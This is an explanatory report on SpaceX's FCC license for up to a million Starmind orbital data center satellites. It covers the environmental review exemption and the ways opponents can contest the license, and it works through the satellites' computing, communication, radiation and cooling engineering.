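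FCC Chairman Brendan Carr publicly sided against Amazon on March 11, five days after it filed its petition. He wrote on X that Amazon should worry about its own deployment deadline instead of filing petitions against companies that were launching thousands of satellites. Amazon was supposed to have half of its 3,232 satellites in orbit by July 30 but had only 212, according to Via Satellite (2026).

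Amazon's delays had no bearing on its argument that SpaceX had left required information out of the application. Carr, the FCC chairman, criticized Amazon's petition before the agency had received SpaceX's reply, and SpaceX quoted his post in a footnote when it filed that reply on March 16. Amazon had good reason to doubt that it would get a sympathetic hearing. This doesn't prove that Carr influenced the Bureau's decision, and the Bureau did impose deadlines that SpaceX didn't want.

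On the day of the grant, Carr called the approval "a historic first" and said Starmind and its competitors would extend America's lead in AI. The FCC is still reviewing other companies' proposals for orbital data centers.

### Why Starlink got less

The FCC was much more cautious about Starlink than about Starmind. SpaceX applied for nearly 30,000 second-generation Starlink satellites in 2020, and the FCC approved 7,500 of them in 2022. On January 9, 2026, three weeks before SpaceX filed the Starmind application, the FCC's Space Bureau approved another 7,500 and deferred the rest (*Authorization and Order*, 2026). The remaining 14,988 were meant for orbits above 600 km, according to SatNews (2026). SpaceX had thus received half of the Starlink satellites it requested after more than five years, while its license for up to a million Starmind satellites took ten months.

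Although these numbers differ, in both decisions the Bureau let SpaceX go ahead below 600 km and made it wait for the higher orbits. It left the higher satellites out of Starlink's authorized total but included them in Starmind's, while requiring another approval before SpaceX could deploy them. Even without that approval, SpaceX can launch almost 200,000 Starmind satellites, about 13 times as many as the 15,000 second-generation Starlinks.

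The difference is partly due to how the two systems use radio. Starlink sends internet traffic over many frequency bands that it shares with other satellites and with users on the ground, and the January order set separate conditions for many of those bands. Starmind would use two frequency ranges, normally only as a backup. Because the agency's main job is preventing interference, a million satellites that rarely transmit can be simpler for it to review than 15,000 that transmit all the time.

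The rules had also changed between the two decisions. The July overhaul, which the FCC (2026) called a "licensing assembly line", began with a proposal to scrap the old satellite rules and write new ones. Amazon had relied on those old rules when it claimed the application was incomplete.

Politics probably played a part too. The new element was AI. The FCC justified the Starmind approval partly by saying it could attract investment and support American leadership in AI, and Carr presented it the same way. He was chairman for both decisions, so a change of leadership can't be the explanation.

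The most likely reason the Bureau authorized a million satellites is that it wanted to show support for American AI. Simpler radio use and new rules can explain why Starmind was approved so quickly, but not why the Bureau chose that number. It could have licensed only the 199,880 satellites that fit below 600 km and deferred the rest, as it had with Starlink, and SpaceX could still have launched the same satellites in its first years. The larger number also makes SpaceX's 2035 deadline harder to meet, because the deadline is for a tenth of the authorized total, which is 100,000 satellites instead of about 20,000. In return, SpaceX has the FCC's approval in principle for the whole constellation, which should help when it asks for the higher orbits.

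## Why was there no environmental review, and can the approval be challenged?

The Space Bureau licensed Starmind without an environmental review because the FCC had decided eight weeks earlier that satellites don't need one. The full Commission voted on September 30, 2026, to exempt space activities from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), according to *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum* (Jewett, 2026). Opponents who want a review will have to defeat that exemption, and they have until late December to start challenging the license.

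### What the law requires

NEPA, which became law on January 1, 1970, applies when a federal agency takes a "major federal action", such as building a dam or licensing a pipeline. If the action could do significant environmental harm, the agency must write an environmental impact statement, which is usually long and open to public comment. If the agency isn't sure, it can write a shorter environmental assessment to find out. It can also declare in advance that a category of actions is normally harmless and skip both documents for those actions. NEPA never forbids a project, so an agency can approve one even after finding that it would damage the environment.

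The FCC put nearly everything it licensed in the harmless category. The draft of its September decision, *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules* (2026), lists the old exceptions, which included building in wilderness areas, threatening endangered species, filling wetlands and putting bright white lights on towers in residential neighborhoods. The list suited radio towers and did not mention satellites burning up or light from orbit.

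Anyone could still petition the FCC to review a particular license. If the bureau in charge agreed that the environmental harm might be significant, the applicant had to prepare an assessment. Opponents of Starlink tried this and failed. The FCC assumed, without deciding, that NEPA covered satellites, and found that the objectors hadn't shown enough harm.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, has twice left standing FCC decisions to approve satellites without an environmental assessment. In *Viasat v. FCC* (2022), it refused to hear Viasat's environmental claim because the company's fear of a collision was too speculative and NEPA doesn't protect businesses from competitors. In 2024, the court considered the merits of the International Dark-Sky Association's challenge to the approval of 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites, and ruled that the FCC had reasonably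 decided against an assessment. Neither ruling settled whether NEPA applies in space.

In 2022, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FCC re-examine whether its blanket exemption from environmental review suited large satellite constellations.

### The October decision

In August 2025, the FCC proposed excluding space operations from NEPA as extraterritorial, as a law firm's analysis explains (Morgan Lewis, *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test*, 2026). Under a September 2026 draft with the same title as that proposal, the launch, deployment and operation of satellites would no longer count as major federal actions. Radar Digital's *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million AI satellites* (2026) dates the decision to October, probably because the FCC released the final text after the vote.

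The legal basis is a 2023 amendment by Congress that excludes "extraterritorial activities or decisions" from NEPA. It defines them as those "with effects located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States". In the Starmind order, the Bureau cited the October decision and required no further review, Radar Digital reports.

The Bureau appears to have had a second argument for skipping the review. Reuters quoted the FCC as calling concerns about re-entering satellites "speculative", according to Semblen's *FCC Approves SpaceX 1 Million-Satellite Constellation*, a roundup of news coverage. If a court struck down the exemption, the FCC could use the argument that won in 2024, that opponents hadn't shown enough harm to require an assessment.

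### Does the reasoning hold up?

The weak point is the word "entirely", because some of the satellites' effects reach the atmosphere and the ground. The FCC's debris rules normally require dead satellites in low orbit to come down and burn up in the atmosphere, and require operators to show that the chance of one injuring someone on the ground is below 1 in 10,000. It is hard to see how the FCC can apply these rules and also treat all the satellites' effects as lying outside the United States.

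If SpaceX replaced all one million satellites every five years, 200,000 would re-enter the atmosphere each year. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so if re-entries were spread evenly, roughly 4,000 a year would happen above American territory. SpaceX could aim for the oceans, but high-altitude winds would still carry some of the residue over the country. Light reflected from the satellites would also reach American telescopes, many of them federally funded.

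SpaceX told the FCC in March that NEPA "clearly does not apply" to extraterritorial activities. In the same filing, it promised to deploy the satellites in phases so that it could monitor their actual effects on the atmosphere and adjust. SpaceX didn't concede that these effects would be significant, but the promise is odd if the project's effects lie entirely outside the country.

TechFreedom (2025), a technology policy group, made a fuller case for the exemption. It argued that courts presume American laws apply only within the United States unless Congress says otherwise, and that Congress has explicitly extended patent and criminal law to space. NEPA passed in 1969, months after the first Moon landing and two years after the Senate debated the Outer Space Treaty, so Congress is unlikely to have left space out of the law by accident.

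That argument is mainly about where the activity takes place, but the FCC makes its licensing decisions in Washington, and the 2023 amendment depends on where the effects occur. A 1993 ruling also complicates the argument. The D.C. Circuit applied NEPA to a National Science Foundation plan to burn food waste in Antarctica, partly because officials had made the decision in the United States and no country has sovereignty over the continent. The 2023 amendment may have superseded that ruling, but only for projects with no effects in the United States.

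Critics focused on the domestic effects. The Center for Space Environmentalism argued that the launches would put tons of soot into the stratosphere above the United States. It called launches and satellites "connected actions", which an agency must review together. That phrase now carries less legal weight because it comes from government-wide NEPA rules that the White House's Council on Environmental Quality rescinded in 2025. A former general counsel of that council co-signed *Comment* (Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear, 2026), which also addressed NEPA and the SpaceX application.

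The FCC has a better answer on launches than on re-entries. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the agency approving a planned railway to carry crude oil out of a Utah basin didn't have to study the drilling and refining the line would encourage, because those were separate projects. It also told lower courts to defer heavily to agencies about how far a review should extend. The FCC can argue that a rocket launch is likewise a separate project, licensed by another agency.

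Re-entry is much harder to separate from the satellite license, since the FCC requires it. The FCC's draft limited reviews to the effects of individual projects, despite objections from a coalition of state attorneys general. This new position on cumulative effects could defeat a request to study all orbital data centers together. But Starmind is a single application for up to a million satellites, so the FCC couldn't avoid their combined effect by considering them one at a time.

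### The mirror satellite

Light pollution raises a different problem, because the FCC says it has no authority over it. The FCC states this most clearly in its *Order and Authorization* (2026) of July 9, which approved Earendil-1, a satellite from the startup Reflect Orbital. The satellite would use a steerable thin-film mirror to shine sunlight onto chosen places at night. The company wants to sell this light to solar farms, among other customers. Commenters cited plans for as many as 50,000 such satellites.

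The American Astronomical Society petitioned against Earendil-1, and more than 1,800 people sent letters. About two thirds of the individual comments seemed to follow templates from advocacy groups. Opponents worried about the mirror's effects on telescopes, wildlife, sleep and pilots, and on the eyes of anyone who looked at it through a large telescope.

The Bureau held that it had authority to license the satellite's radio and review its debris plan, but not to regulate its mirror. It relied partly on *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. The FCC must find that a license serves the public interest, but the Bureau concluded that this general duty didn't let it regulate everything a satellite does. It also reasoned that NEPA doesn't require an agency to study effects it has no power to regulate.

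This is a more serious argument than extraterritoriality, because there is little point in making an agency study harm that it can't legally act on. But the FCC has been selective in how it interprets its powers. Its debris rules rest on a law that requires it to encourage "the larger and more effective use of radio in the public interest". If that wording allows the FCC to refuse a satellite because it might create debris, it is unclear what else the wording allows, though debris at least threatens other satellites' radio services.

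The Bureau added that it would have approved Earendil-1 even if it had authority over the mirror, because it was a single test satellite with a two-year license. It refused to consider the possible effects of thousands of mirrors because Reflect Orbital hadn't applied for them. The Bureau couldn't dismiss objections to Starmind for that reason, since SpaceX had applied for up to one million satellites, but its view of its jurisdiction still counted against the astronomers.

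### What the Federal Aviation Administration reviews

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches and still has to assess their environmental effects, as Radar Digital notes. It generally assesses each launch site separately. In May 2025, for example, it approved up to 25 Starship launches a year from Texas after assessing effects such as noise and harm to wildlife. SpaceX will need FAA approval for the much higher launch rates that Starmind requires, which gives opponents another chance to object.

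The FAA's duties end well short of the full project. It licenses the return of vehicles designed to survive re-entry, such as crew capsules, and a satellite that burns up doesn't qualify. FAA payload reviews also leave aside matters that the FCC regulates. That leaves three effects without an environmental review:

| Effect | FAA | FCC |
|---|---|---|
| Launch noise and pollution | Reviews under NEPA | Leaves to the FAA |
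| Satellites burning up | Does not license | Requires disposal, but exempts it from NEPA |
| Reflected sunlight | Does not license | Disclaims authority |
| Combined effect of launches, re-entries and light | Reviews launches only | Exempts from NEPA |

Congress could assign these duties to someone. It has spent nearly a decade on bills to regulate commercial space activity without passing a comprehensive law, according to the National Law Review. An executive order has directed the Department of Commerce to evaluate ways of regulating new kinds of space activity.

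### How opponents can contest the license

On July 8, 2026, the day before the Reflect Orbital decision, the environmental groups DarkSky International, Environment America and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) filed their *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026). PEER had already argued the point in its *Reply to Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to comments* (2026). The three groups wanted the FCC to stop considering orbital data centers until it had studied their combined effects. In *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*, their lawyers at the nonprofit Earthjustice promised to sue if necessary.

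PEER's director, Tim Whitehouse, called the approval "reckless", according to *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (Alaska Native News, 2026). Jan Hasselman of Earthjustice accused the FCC of ignoring the law and trying to hide it with a "holiday filing", as the order came out the day before Thanksgiving. On December 7, *Pollution and collision risks* (Pultarova, 2026) reported that opponents in the United States and abroad were looking for ways to overturn the decision.

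They have several options:

| Route | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Petition for reconsideration | Space Bureau or full Commission | December 28, 2026 |
| Application for review | Full Commission | December 28, 2026 |
| Review on the Commission's own initiative | Full Commission | January 4, 2027 |
| Appeal of the license | D.C. Circuit | 30 days after the Commission rules |
| Direct challenge to the NEPA exemption | Federal appeals court | 60 days after official publication |
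| New legislation | Congress | None |

The first two deadlines are 30 days after the order's release. The thirtieth day is Christmas, so opponents get until the following Monday.

Because the Space Bureau issued the license, opponents must ask the full Commission to review it before they can go to court, and the Commission has no fixed deadline for answering. Challengers to the second-generation Starlink license skipped this step because the full Commission had voted on that license. Here the Commission would be reviewing an order that its chairman has praised and that relies on an exemption the Commission itself adopted, so opponents will probably lose at this stage.

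The license stays in force in the meantime unless the FCC or a court suspends it. The D.C. Circuit took about 16 months to rule on the 2021 Starlink decision and 19 months on the 2022 one. At that pace, a Starmind ruling would come in 2028 or later, possibly after the first satellites are in orbit.

DarkSky and the astronomers would make better plaintiffs on NEPA than Amazon or Viasat, given how the court treated Viasat in 2022. The American Astronomical Society cited the 2024 ruling in the Reflect Orbital case to support its right to sue, though the Bureau declined to decide the point. The best argument for these groups would be that re-entries affect the United States. *Loper Bright* could help them with this argument, because judges would interpret the word "entirely" for themselves. *Seven County* would help the FCC if the dispute depended on how much harm the opponents had shown.

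A successful legal challenge might not stop Starmind. A court could order the FCC to conduct an environmental review but leave the license in force in the meantime, and the FCC could then approve the same satellites again. The review would still put the expected damage on record and give SpaceX a reason to reduce it.

Congress could cancel the license or give an agency power to regulate satellite brightness. It could also overturn the NEPA exemption under the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities in both houses strike down a recent agency rule. But the president can veto any of these measures, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

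The order already authorizes orbits up to 1,002 km, but it did not settle how SpaceX may dispose of satellites above 600 km. SpaceX will need to apply for a license modification to resolve that. The application will be a separate proceeding, in which opponents can object and then challenge the decision in court.

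## How would a Starmind satellite compute and communicate?

The FCC didn't examine whether Starmind's satellites could do useful computing, so almost everything known about the hardware comes from SpaceX and Musk. SpaceX has published one design, AI1, for sun-synchronous orbits. According to TechSpot, its solar arrays and cooling technology come from the newest Starlink satellites. SpaceX engineer Ian Dahl says AI1 is simpler than a Starlink satellite because it doesn't need the same large antennas.

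### The AI1 satellite

The design keeps changing. Basenor's *SpaceX AI Sat Mini* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog, describes SpaceX's March 2026 plan for a satellite more than 170 meters long with about 100 kilowatts for its chips. AI1, which Musk presented in a June video, had a shorter span of 70 meters and a higher average power of 120 kilowatts (Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite*, 2026). In July Musk raised the average to about 160 kilowatts and the peak to about 250, with batteries helping to supply the peak (Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite*, 2026). In October he said the solar arrays would produce more than 250 kilowatts, about 20% more than those of the International Space Station (Jin's *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, 2026).

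| Feature | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Span | 70 m | SpaceX's website |
| | more than 75 m | A post Musk replied to in October |
| Height | 20 m | SpaceX's website |
| Power for computing | 120 kW average, 150 kW peak | SpaceX's website |
| | about 160 kW average, 250 kW peak | Musk in July |
| Solar array output | more than 250 kW | Musk in October |
| Solar array area | about 930 m² | Outside estimate |
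| Mass | 3 metric tons | SpaceX's debris calculations for the FCC |
| Chips | 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs | SpaceX and Musk, according to Jin |
| Design life | about 5 years | Outside estimate, based on the life of AI chips |

The estimated area is slightly more than two basketball courts. It assumes solar cells that convert 22% of sunlight and cover 90% of the panel surface. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's Project Suncatcher, attributes these figures to Starlink's panels.

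SpaceX's website gives AI1's efficiency, 70 kilowatts per ton, but not its total mass. At that ratio, the original 150-kilowatt version would weigh 2.1 tons and a 250-kilowatt version 3.6 tons, so the 3 tons in the FCC filing is plausible. It is still ambitious compared with a Starlink v2 mini, which weighs 575 kg and, the Google researchers estimated, has about 28 kilowatts of solar panels, or 49 kilowatts per ton. AI1 would need a better ratio while carrying a rack of computers. Nvidia's earlier rack of 72 GPUs, built for use on the ground, weighed about 1.4 tons, nearly half of AI1's mass, so SpaceX would need a much lighter version.

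GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most of the world's AI computing. SpaceX says AI1 can use chips from any supplier. The company plans to make its own chips with Tesla in a factory called Terafab, but for now it is working with Nvidia. Nvidia also has a module for spacecraft, the Space-1 Vera Rubin, which it says can do up to 25 times as much AI processing as its H100 chip, according to Techstrong IT. With 72 GPUs each, a million satellites would carry 72 million. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) gives a range of tens of millions to 100 million GPUs.

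AI1 may not suit the half of the constellation that would fly in orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator. Running the chips at 160 kilowatts through 35 minutes of shadow takes about 93 kilowatt-hours, which would need more than 600 kg of batteries at 150 watt-hours per kilogram. The actual mass would be higher, because batteries wear out quickly if they drain completely 14 or 15 times a day. SpaceX has published no design for these orbits.

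### A request's trip to orbit and back

Starlink would carry Starmind's traffic, so someone with a Starlink dish could reach a Starmind satellite almost directly. Everyone else's requests would first travel over the ordinary internet to a Starlink ground station.

Suppose someone in New York uses a Starlink dish to ask a question at noon, near an equinox. The nearest dawn-dusk satellites are then roughly 6,000 km away, close to the North Pole. These rough delays combine the travel time of light with an allowance for radio scheduling and switching:

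| Step | Delay | Data rate |
|---|---|---|
| The dish sends the question to a Starlink satellite | 12–14 milliseconds | Hundreds of megabits per second |
| Starlink satellites relay it by laser | 20–30 milliseconds | About 100 gigabits per second |
| A Starlink satellite passes it to a Starmind satellite | 1–3 milliseconds | Not published |
| The chips produce an answer | Often several seconds | Does not apply |
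| The answer returns by the same route | 33–47 milliseconds | As above |

The trip adds less than a tenth of a second, about as much as using a data center across an ocean. That hardly matters for a chatbot or an AI agent writing software, but a robot that has to react instantly would do better with a computer nearby. The delay depends on place and time of day. At noon or midnight on the equator, the day-night line is a quarter of the way around the world, so the signal takes about 17 milliseconds longer each way than from New York. Satellites in the 30-degree orbits could sometimes be much closer.

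Text needs very little bandwidth. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words averaging about four bytes. A satellite that wrote a million tokens a second would send 32 megabits a second, or 0.03% of what one of Starlink's 100-gigabit lasers can carry. A million such satellites would send 32 terabits a second, about 3% of a petabit, the scale SpaceX gave for the capacity of Starlink's laser network. Video takes far more data, and it would share Starlink's radio links to the ground with internet customers. SatNews reported in January that SpaceX also wants to offer those customers gigabit speeds.

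SpaceX can use Starlink to reach the ground at first, but other operators may have to build their own link. The Google researchers considered radio good enough for a pilot project but expected a large system to need laser links to the ground, which have to cope with turbulent air and fast-moving satellites. NASA's TBIRD mission sent data to the ground by laser at 200 gigabits a second in 2023.

SpaceX would also need software to choose a satellite for each request. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) argues that such software must account for each satellite's physical condition and orbit. A satellite with free chips might have a low battery or be moving away from the user. Ground data centers face similar problems, except those caused by movement.

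### Inference and training

Inference means running a finished model, and one satellite can often do it alone. A model consists of numbers called parameters, and a trillion of them at two bytes each fill 2 terabytes. The GPUs in a Rubin rack have about 20 terabytes of fast memory in total, enough to hold the model and serve many users at once. The GPUs exchange data constantly, but over short connections inside the rack. Loading a new model of this size over a 100-gigabit laser link would take less than three minutes.

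Training is much harder to spread across satellites. The chips process a batch of data, calculate how each parameter should change, and combine their results before starting the next batch. If every satellite held a copy of that trillion-parameter model, each would have to send about 2 terabytes of changes after every batch, which would take 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit link. Over 100,000 batches, these transfers would take about 185 days, compared with less than two days over a link 100 times as fast. Researchers are developing training methods that need less communication, but the largest training runs still use tens of thousands of closely connected chips.

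SpaceX appears to be designing AI1 for inference. According to Basenor, Musk said in July that the satellite's average power is lower than its peak because GPUs doing inference around the clock use about two thirds of their peak power. SpaceX's website also describes satellites that send AI results back to Earth. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* concludes that limited bandwidth between satellites will probably confine orbital data centers to inference, at least early on.

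Some training work could still move to orbit. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that went well. Making the attempts is inference, so separate satellites could make them and send the results to a training center on the ground.

### Google's design for training in orbit

A satellite system for training AI models would look very different. Google's Project Suncatcher researchers estimated that each link between satellites would have to carry about 10 terabits a second to match a data center on the ground. Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second.

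The usual distances are too long for faster links because a laser beam spreads as it travels. Beyond a few kilometers, the power that reaches the receiver falls with the square of the distance:

P ∝ 1/d²

With a 5-watt laser and 10 cm telescopes, a receiver 5,000 km away collects at most 1.6 microwatts. Google wants to use the fast equipment found in ground data centers, which sends 24 colors of light through one telescope, each carrying 400 gigabits a second, for a total of 9.6 terabits a second. This equipment needs to receive about 240 microwatts, 150 times as much, so the satellites have to be much closer together. The researchers put the limit at about 300 km. At still shorter distances, the beams spread so little that several fit side by side in the same 10 cm opening, four at 1.25 km and 16 at 320 meters.

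The 81 satellites in Google's example would stay within 1 km of the cluster's center, at an altitude of 650 km. Neighbors would be 100 to 200 meters apart. Each satellite would follow a slightly different orbit but take the same time to circle the Earth, so the cluster would stretch and shrink twice per orbit without drifting apart. The Earth's bulge would disturb this pattern, but slightly adjusting the cluster's shape would reduce the correction needed by a satellite at its edge to less than 3 meters per second a year. Air resistance and other forces would add to that, but the propellant needed seems manageable.

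No constellation had flown that close together when the paper appeared, and the paper's orbits come from simulations. The researchers tested the links only on a laboratory bench, where off-the-shelf parts sent 800 gigabits a second in each direction across a short gap. That is eight times the speed of Starlink's lasers, but less than a tenth of the 10-terabit target. The links would also have to track moving satellites in orbit, and a 5 km link would need aim accurate to about 5 mm at the far end. Google expects this to be well within reach because existing laser terminals work across thousands of kilometers.

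A full Starmind constellation might have some links short enough for training. SpaceX's May layout put about 5,000 to 5,800 satellites in each sun-synchronous plane. If they were evenly spaced, neighbors would be 8 or 9 km apart, far inside Google's 300 km limit. But the satellites would form a long line, so data would have to pass through many of them to cross a group. SpaceX hasn't published the speed of Starmind's lasers or announced plans for this kind of training.

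Another way around the problem is to build a larger satellite. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes one long panel that combines solar cells, chips and radiators, with copper connections carrying 800 gigabits a second across half a meter. This design doesn't need precise formation flying, but its computing capacity still depends on how large a panel one satellite can carry.

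### Radiation

Radiation damages chips in two main ways. Over months and years, charge builds up in a chip's insulating layers until its circuits no longer work properly. A single particle can also cause an instant fault, for example by flipping a bit from 0 to 1. Some faults crash the computer, while others produce a wrong number without warning. Scientific American notes that engineers can add shielding or use software that detects and corrects errors.

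Google tested Trillium, one of its tensor processing units (TPUs), for both kinds of damage. TPUs are AI chips that do much the same job as GPUs. At a University of California, Davis laboratory, the researchers placed a working TPU and its host server in a proton beam and ran memory tests, calculations and a language model while the dose built up. They expected a chip in Google's chosen orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum, to receive about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission.

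The high-bandwidth memory was the first part to show problems, after 2,000 rad, or 2.7 times the dose expected over five years. In all other tests, the system kept working up to 15,000 rad, which is 20 times the expected dose and the most the researchers gave a single chip. They found no permanent failures from accumulated radiation, an encouraging result for chips that Google built for ordinary data centers.

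Instant faults were more common. The table below applies the measured rates to a dose of 150 rad a year. Its last column assumes that each of the 72 GPUs in AI1 would be as sensitive as Google's chip.

| Fault | Dose per fault | One chip | 72 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent wrong result | about 17 rad | every 41 days | every 14 hours |
| Memory error that the hardware can't correct | about 44 rad | every 3.5 months | every 36 hours |
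| Chip crash | about 5,000 rad | every 33 years | every 5 to 6 months |

These rates look tolerable for inference. The Google researchers calculated that a chip producing one answer a second would make about one silent error per 3 million answers. A user could also repeat a failed request. Training is riskier because a wrong number from one chip can spread to the others when they combine their results. The researchers said the effect on training needed more study.

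The result may not carry over directly to Starmind. Nvidia's chips could be more or less sensitive than Google's. Cosmic rays also include heavy nuclei that deposit far more energy in a single strike than the protons in the test. Google assumed an altitude of 650 km, while Starmind's highest shells would be near 1,000 km, where the Earth's magnetic field traps more protons. If the dose there were three times as high, for example, the memory would reach 2,000 rad after about four and a half years instead of 13.

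More shielding would help, but it is heavy. A 10 mm layer of aluminum weighs 27 kg per square meter, so enclosing something the size of a server rack would take roughly 240 kg, about 8% of AI1's mass. The satellite's structure would already provide some of that protection.

Experience with AI chips in space is limited. NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity used ordinary commercial electronics and flew 72 times over almost three years, but its processor was far smaller than an AI chip. In the closest test so far, Starcloud used an Nvidia H100 in orbit to run one of Google's small Gemma models and to train a tiny language model on Shakespeare's works. The test showed that a data center GPU can survive launch and do AI work in orbit, but one chip is too small a sample to estimate a failure rate for a fleet.

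### Failed chips stay failed

When a chip fails in a data center on the ground, a technician replaces it. The Google researchers called this "obviously impracticable in space" and said the simplest solution was to launch spares. A satellite could also keep working with fewer chips. A satellite that started with 72 GPUs and lost 5% of the remaining ones each year, to radiation or any other cause, would have about 56 after five years.

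But the solar panels and radiators would still be sized for all 72. Forethought estimated that orbital data centers might need about 38% more of this equipment over five years because nobody can replace failed chips. This adds to the cost of using short-lived chips in orbit. Spare chips also can't help if the satellite loses a part that every chip depends on, such as its cooling pump or its only working laser.

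Upgrades have the same problem. SpaceX says its modular design will let it adopt new processors continuously, but in practice it would have to replace the entire satellite, including the power supply and cooling system. A ground operator can install new chips in an existing building and keep using both.

SpaceX hasn't published a design life for AI1. The five-year figure is the expected life of data center GPUs, according to *SpaceX’s orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste*. Some chips would probably last longer, but SpaceX might still replace them because newer ones do more work with the same power.

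A five-year life would also make the FCC's deadlines harder to meet. The 100,000 satellites due by November 2035 would reach the end of their lives by November 2040, when the license calls for the full constellation. SpaceX would therefore have to launch all one million satellites between those dates, then about 550 replacements a day to maintain that number.

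## Can computers be cooled in space?

Computers can be kept cool in space, and the International Space Station (ISS) has done it for more than two decades. It is much less certain that a satellite of about three tons can carry a cooling system for 120 kilowatts or more of AI chips.

Space is cold, but it is also a vacuum, with almost nothing to carry heat away from a computer. A vacuum flask keeps coffee hot for the same reason. On Earth, flowing air or water removes heat from a data center, a process called convection. A satellite has to radiate its heat as infrared light, which all warm objects emit, though slowly at everyday temperatures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in March 2026 that "in space, there's no convection, there's just radiation" and that engineers still had to solve the cooling problem, according to The Jerusalem Post.

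SpaceX presents cooling in space as an advantage. The company says on its website that "heat radiates freely into the vacuum of space" and that, without chillers and fans, its satellites would use about a tenth as much power for cooling as data centers on the ground. It may be right about power, because a warm panel radiates heat without using electricity. But data centers on the ground can usually cool the water for Nvidia's newest racks with outdoor air instead of chillers, because Nvidia designed those racks to accept water as warm as 45 °C. SpaceX's comparison also leaves out the size and weight of the radiators, the panels that give off the heat.

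### From chip to radiator

*Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes how a chip's heat gets into space. The heat passes through the chip's packaging into a cold plate, a metal block with coolant running through it. A pump moves the warm coolant to the radiator, where the heat spreads through the panel and leaves its surface as infrared light. The cooled liquid then returns to the chips.

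Heat flows only from hotter to colder, so the temperature drops at every step:

chip temperature = radiator temperature + drops across the packaging, cold plate, coolant loop and panel

Engineers can reduce the temperature drop across the coolant loop by pumping the coolant faster. If water warms by 10 °C as it passes the chips, removing 100 kilowatts of heat takes about 2.4 kg of water per second. Limiting the warming to 5 °C requires twice the flow and more than twice the pumping power, because faster flow also meets more resistance.

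According to NASA's *Active Thermal Control System (ATCS) Overview* (2021), the ISS also pumps fluid around closed loops. Its outdoor loops use ammonia, which TechSpot considers a more plausible coolant than water for AI1. Water could freeze in the radiators if a satellite stopped computing in the Earth's shadow, whereas ammonia stays liquid down to about −78 °C. Even ammonia could freeze in some conditions. According to *Predictions of Freeze and Thaw Processes*, the effective temperature of the ISS radiators' surroundings can range from −112 °C to 116 °C, depending on the station's orbit and orientation.

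### How large a radiator has to be

A flat panel that radiates from both sides gives off heat at the rate

P = 2εσAT⁴

where P is the power in watts and A is the area of the panel in square meters, counting one side. T is its temperature in kelvins, which start at absolute zero (0 °C is 273 K). The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates, from 0 for a surface that emits nothing to 1 for a perfect emitter. The Stefan–Boltzmann constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The 2 is there because the panel has two sides.

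A satellite that produces 100 kilowatts of heat would need 121 square meters of radiator panel at 300 K (27 °C), where each square meter gives off about 827 watts. At 350 K (77 °C), each square meter gives off about 1,530 watts, so 65 square meters are enough. Both figures assume an emissivity of 0.9, typical of a good radiator coating.

These figures are too low because the panel also absorbs heat. At an altitude of 700 km, an upright panel receives roughly 50 watts per square meter on each side from the Earth's infrared radiation. Sunlight reflected by the Earth and heat from the satellite's solar panels add to that, so a reasonable total is 100 watts per square meter on each side. A commenter on Forethought's analysis of orbital data centers put the effective temperature of the surroundings at about −60 °C, which gives nearly the same amount.

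| Radiator temperature | Panel for 100 kW, no absorbed heat | Panel for 100 kW, absorbing 100 W/m² per side |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 121 m² | 160 m² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 65 m² | 75 m² |

The cooler radiator has to grow by 32% and the hotter one by only 15%, because the same absorbed heat offsets a larger share of the heat that the cooler radiator emits.

Direct sunlight would be much worse. A white radiator panel that absorbed 20% of the sunlight would take in another 272 watts per square meter on its sunlit side, and the satellite would need about 280 square meters of radiator at 300 K. The radiator therefore has to stay edge-on to the Sun. This is fairly easy in a dawn-dusk orbit, where the solar panels face the Sun and the radiator can stand at a right angle behind them.

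Turyshev's main example is less favorable, with 2,500 square meters of radiating surface for a megawatt of computing, or 125 square meters of two-sided panel per 100 kilowatts. This is partly because he includes heat from the rest of the spacecraft and assumes that other parts block some of the radiator's view of space.

### Why not run the radiators hotter?

A radiator's heat output rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so a slightly hotter radiator can be much smaller. Going from 350 to 385 K would cut the ideal area by nearly a third. But the chips are always hotter than the radiator. If the temperature drops by a total of 20 °C between them, a radiator at 77 °C (350 K) means chips at 97 °C, and hot chips waste more power, have to slow down and wear out sooner.

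The chips are probably those in Kyber Galaxy, a space version of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy on December 1, 2026, and is designing it with SpaceX. If it needs coolant at 45 °C or below, as the ground version does, the radiator might average about 50 °C. At that temperature, with the same absorbed heat as before, shedding 100 kilowatts would take 110 square meters of radiator.

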